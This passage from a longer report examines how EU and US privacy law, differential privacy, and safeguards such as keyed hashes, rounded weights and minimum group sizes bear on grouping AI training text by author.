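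Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. A Council working paper proposes moving the test for identifiability from the GDPR's introduction into its binding text. It also proposes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation works.

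The parts about AI training are also controversial. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the Commission's proposals to recognise AI development as a legitimate interest and to allow sensitive data that appears in training sets incidentally. The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) accuses member states of approving the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The European Parliament has paused its own talks because of disagreements within its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The existing GDPR rules therefore still apply.

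### Sensitive traits and bias correction

The GDPR generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these cover race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, genetic data, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Age, gender and income are not on the list, but they are still personal data.

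Inferred traits can fall under the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that required some officials to publish their partner's name, and held that such data counts as sensitive because readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 judgment against Meta, the court added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct. A classifier that labels bloggers as probably Black would therefore create sensitive data even when the label was wrong. Whether a label of African American Language does so is more debatable, since dialect does not establish a writer's race.

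Exceptions include explicit consent and data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Someone who writes "I am a Catholic priest" on a public about page has probably made their religion public in this sense. The second exception would not cover a guess that the writer of an unsigned blog is Catholic.

The EU's AI Act provides another exception, for correcting bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analysed the original version, which applied only to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which is separate from the unfinished bill on the GDPR, replaced that version with a broader Article 4a. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP. Providers of other AI systems and models, and the organisations that deploy them,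 can now use the exception too.

The processing must be strictly necessary to find or correct a bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict and document access, keep the sensitive data from all other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. The data protection authorities had asked for this narrow approach in January, as the National Law Review reported.

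Article 4a could plausibly cover a test of whether a filter removes more writing by one ethnic group and makes the model work worse for that group. It fits much less well with a general aim of giving every blogger equal influence on a training corpus, because unequal influence is not in itself discrimination. A developer who relied on Article 4a also could not publish a corpus with the sensitive labels attached, because of the ban on sharing. The exception lifts only the ban on processing special categories of data, so the developer still needs an ordinary legal ground such as legitimate interests.

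### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Federal rules cover particular areas, such as medical records and online services for children, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. About twenty states have general privacy laws.

Many of these laws exempt public information. California's law, for example, does not cover information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. This exemption would probably cover Anna's blog posts. But California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that inferences a business draws about someone can be personal information even when they come from public sources. A trait that a developer inferred from Anna's posts could come under the law even if the posts themselves do not. It is less clear how this would apply to a link between two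 public accounts.

California's right to delete is narrower than Europe's because it covers only information that a business collected directly from the person. However, a company that sold an author index might count as a data broker, and since August 2026 California has required data brokers to process deletion requests submitted through a single state website.

### What grouping can do for writers

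An author index can also give writers more control over their data. Under the GDPR, people can object to the use of their data and in many cases have it deleted. A developer who receives such a request needs to find all of the person's text, including posts the person has forgotten. The usual way to refuse crawlers is a file on the website, which only the site's owner controls. Grouping text by author could let a developer respect an opt-out by a single forum member as well.

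BigCode, a research project that built an open corpus of source code called The Stack, has a tool that lets programmers enter their GitHub username, see which of their projects are in the corpus, and ask to have them removed. Matching projects to usernames is easy because each project's address includes the account name, and the lookup reveals nothing that GitHub does not already show.

The argument does not justify an index of everyone. The GDPR does not require an organisation to collect extra information just to identify people who might make requests. Anna can instead supply the addresses of her own pages and prove they are hers by placing a code on them. The developer can then search for those addresses and for copies of the text. This exposes only what she chooses to reveal, though it will miss pages she has forgotten. It also avoids deleting a stranger's writing because a style model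 wrongly attributed it to her.

Removing text from a corpus affects only later training. A model already trained on the text may still have memorised some of it, and reliably removing one person's influence from a large model is difficult without retraining it. It is better to limit that influence during training.

### Protecting a whole person during training

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one part of its data. Suppose M is a training method that includes some randomness, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one unit of data. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible models,

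P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means anyone who examines the model can learn little about whether the unit was in the data. The term δ allows a very small probability that this limit fails. The protected unit is one passage of training text in sequence-level privacy, and everything one person contributed in user-level privacy.

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, was trained with sequence-level differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. This guarantee applies directly to a fact about a person that appears in only one passage. If the person's writing fills ten passages, the bound on ε for all of them together is ten times as large. The factor e^ε, which roughly limits how much the text can change the probability of any output, then rises from about 7 to about 485 million. A limit that high guarantees almost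 no protection, although the actual risk may be much lower than this worst case.

People who write little can have the same problem. In the Reddit collection that Charles and colleagues described, a typical member might have about a dozen short comments, each in a different thread and training passage.

To protect whole users, the training method first has to group the text by user. At each step it selects B users and works out g_u, the change to the model's parameters that user u's text would produce. It then computes

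update = (1/B) · [Σ_u clip(g_u, C) + noise]

Clipping shrinks any change larger than C to size C, so no user can move the model more than a fixed amount. The random noise is large enough to hide a change of size C. Clipping also prevents prolific writers from dominating a step, so this method partly achieves the effect of per-author balancing.

Developers of recent private models protect individual sequences rather than users, mainly because web text has no reliable user labels. Google noted that user-level privacy would be better where each token clearly belongs to a user. Documents with several authors are also difficult to handle, since removing one person's contribution can change text that others wrote too. User-level privacy also tends to reduce accuracy more, because the noise has to hide everything a person wrote, and averaging over enough users to offset it takes a great deal of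 computation. Even with sequence-level privacy, VaultGemma performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

Grouping errors affect privacy and balancing differently. If a developer splits Anna's writing among five groups, her ε is up to five times as large as the developer believes. If the developer merges her with 1,000 other bloggers, clipping limits the influence of the whole group, and her ε at most doubles. Merging therefore removes nearly all of a blogger's training weight but does little harm to their privacy. A developer could group pages by registered domain for privacy and by hostname for balancing. Neither grouping would link northwind to Anna's blog, so the guarantee would still not cover all her writing together.

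### Safeguards for an author index

The simplest safeguard is to replace each name or username with a hash, a code that a program computes from it. Ordinary hashes provide little protection, because anyone can compute the hash of every public username on a forum and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. But neither method hides which documents belong together. Someone who finds a sentence from a person's blog in the corpus can see its code, then read everything else with the same code. In 2006, AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from the searches listed under her number.

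Balancing needs only the size of each group, so a developer can calculate the weights, then keep the counts and delete the list of who wrote what. The weights can still reveal the groups because they depend on group size. If only one writer has exactly 48,213 tokens, every document with the corresponding weight is by that writer. Rounding the weights largely solves this. If the developer sorts groups into ten bands, each covering a doubling in size, no weight within those bands has to be wrong by more than about 41 per cent. With as many groups as C4 has domains, a band would contain 1.6 million groups on average. A band with only a few groups would still be revealing, so the developer should merge it with the next one.

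A developer who deletes the list can no longer use it for deletion requests or to check the grouping for errors. Deleting it also offers no protection while the program is running, or against someone who repeats the work using the same public pages.

A developer might use or publish a label only if at least 50 writers share it. This rule suits social groups better than authors, because a group that represents one author always has one member. Even social groups quickly become small when labels are combined. Fifty regions, 100 occupations and ten age bands make 50,000 combinations, so the 2.6 million individuals in *AboutMe* would average 52 per combination. Many combinations would contain one person or none. Comparing two versions of a corpus can also expose someone. If a group shrinks from 51 to 50 just after Anna asks for deletion, anyone who knows about her request can infer that she belonged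 to it. A minimum size also excludes the smallest communities, which a developer may most want to help.

Using only traits that people have stated avoids the errors of inference, and Lucy and colleagues took this approach when they left out race and gender. The approach still risks moving information from one setting to another. Northwind's statement about bipolar disorder was meant for other members of the forum, and an index that attaches it to Anna's blog reveals it to a different audience. Statements also go out of date, for instance when someone leaves a religion. A developer who uses such statements should attach each one only to the account that posted it, not to linked accounts.

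Asking a community for permission respects its members more than studying them in secret. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shares its language recordings under terms meant to ensure that Māori people benefit from them. A forum could likewise vote on whether to allow grouping by account, and on what terms. But consent under the GDPR has to come from each person, so a majority cannot give it for everyone else. Former members may never hear about the vote, and members with the most to lose may be afraid to object publicly. A vote therefore works best as an additional condition, alongside an individual right to opt out.

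Another option is to rewrite the text with a language model to disguise the features that identify a writer, as Zhang and Zhang propose. This may suit a whistleblower, but in a training corpus it would remove the variety of voices that balancing is supposed to preserve.

The safest practical design would give up some accuracy. The developer would group text only by account and by site, which any reader can already see, and would link sites to each other only to limit large operators. The program would run on a restricted machine, keep only rounded weights, and delete the groups once the developer had checked them. Writers could ask for removal by proving that a page or account was theirs. Anna would then count twice, once for her blog and once as northwind, but the index would contain no link between the two that someone could steal.
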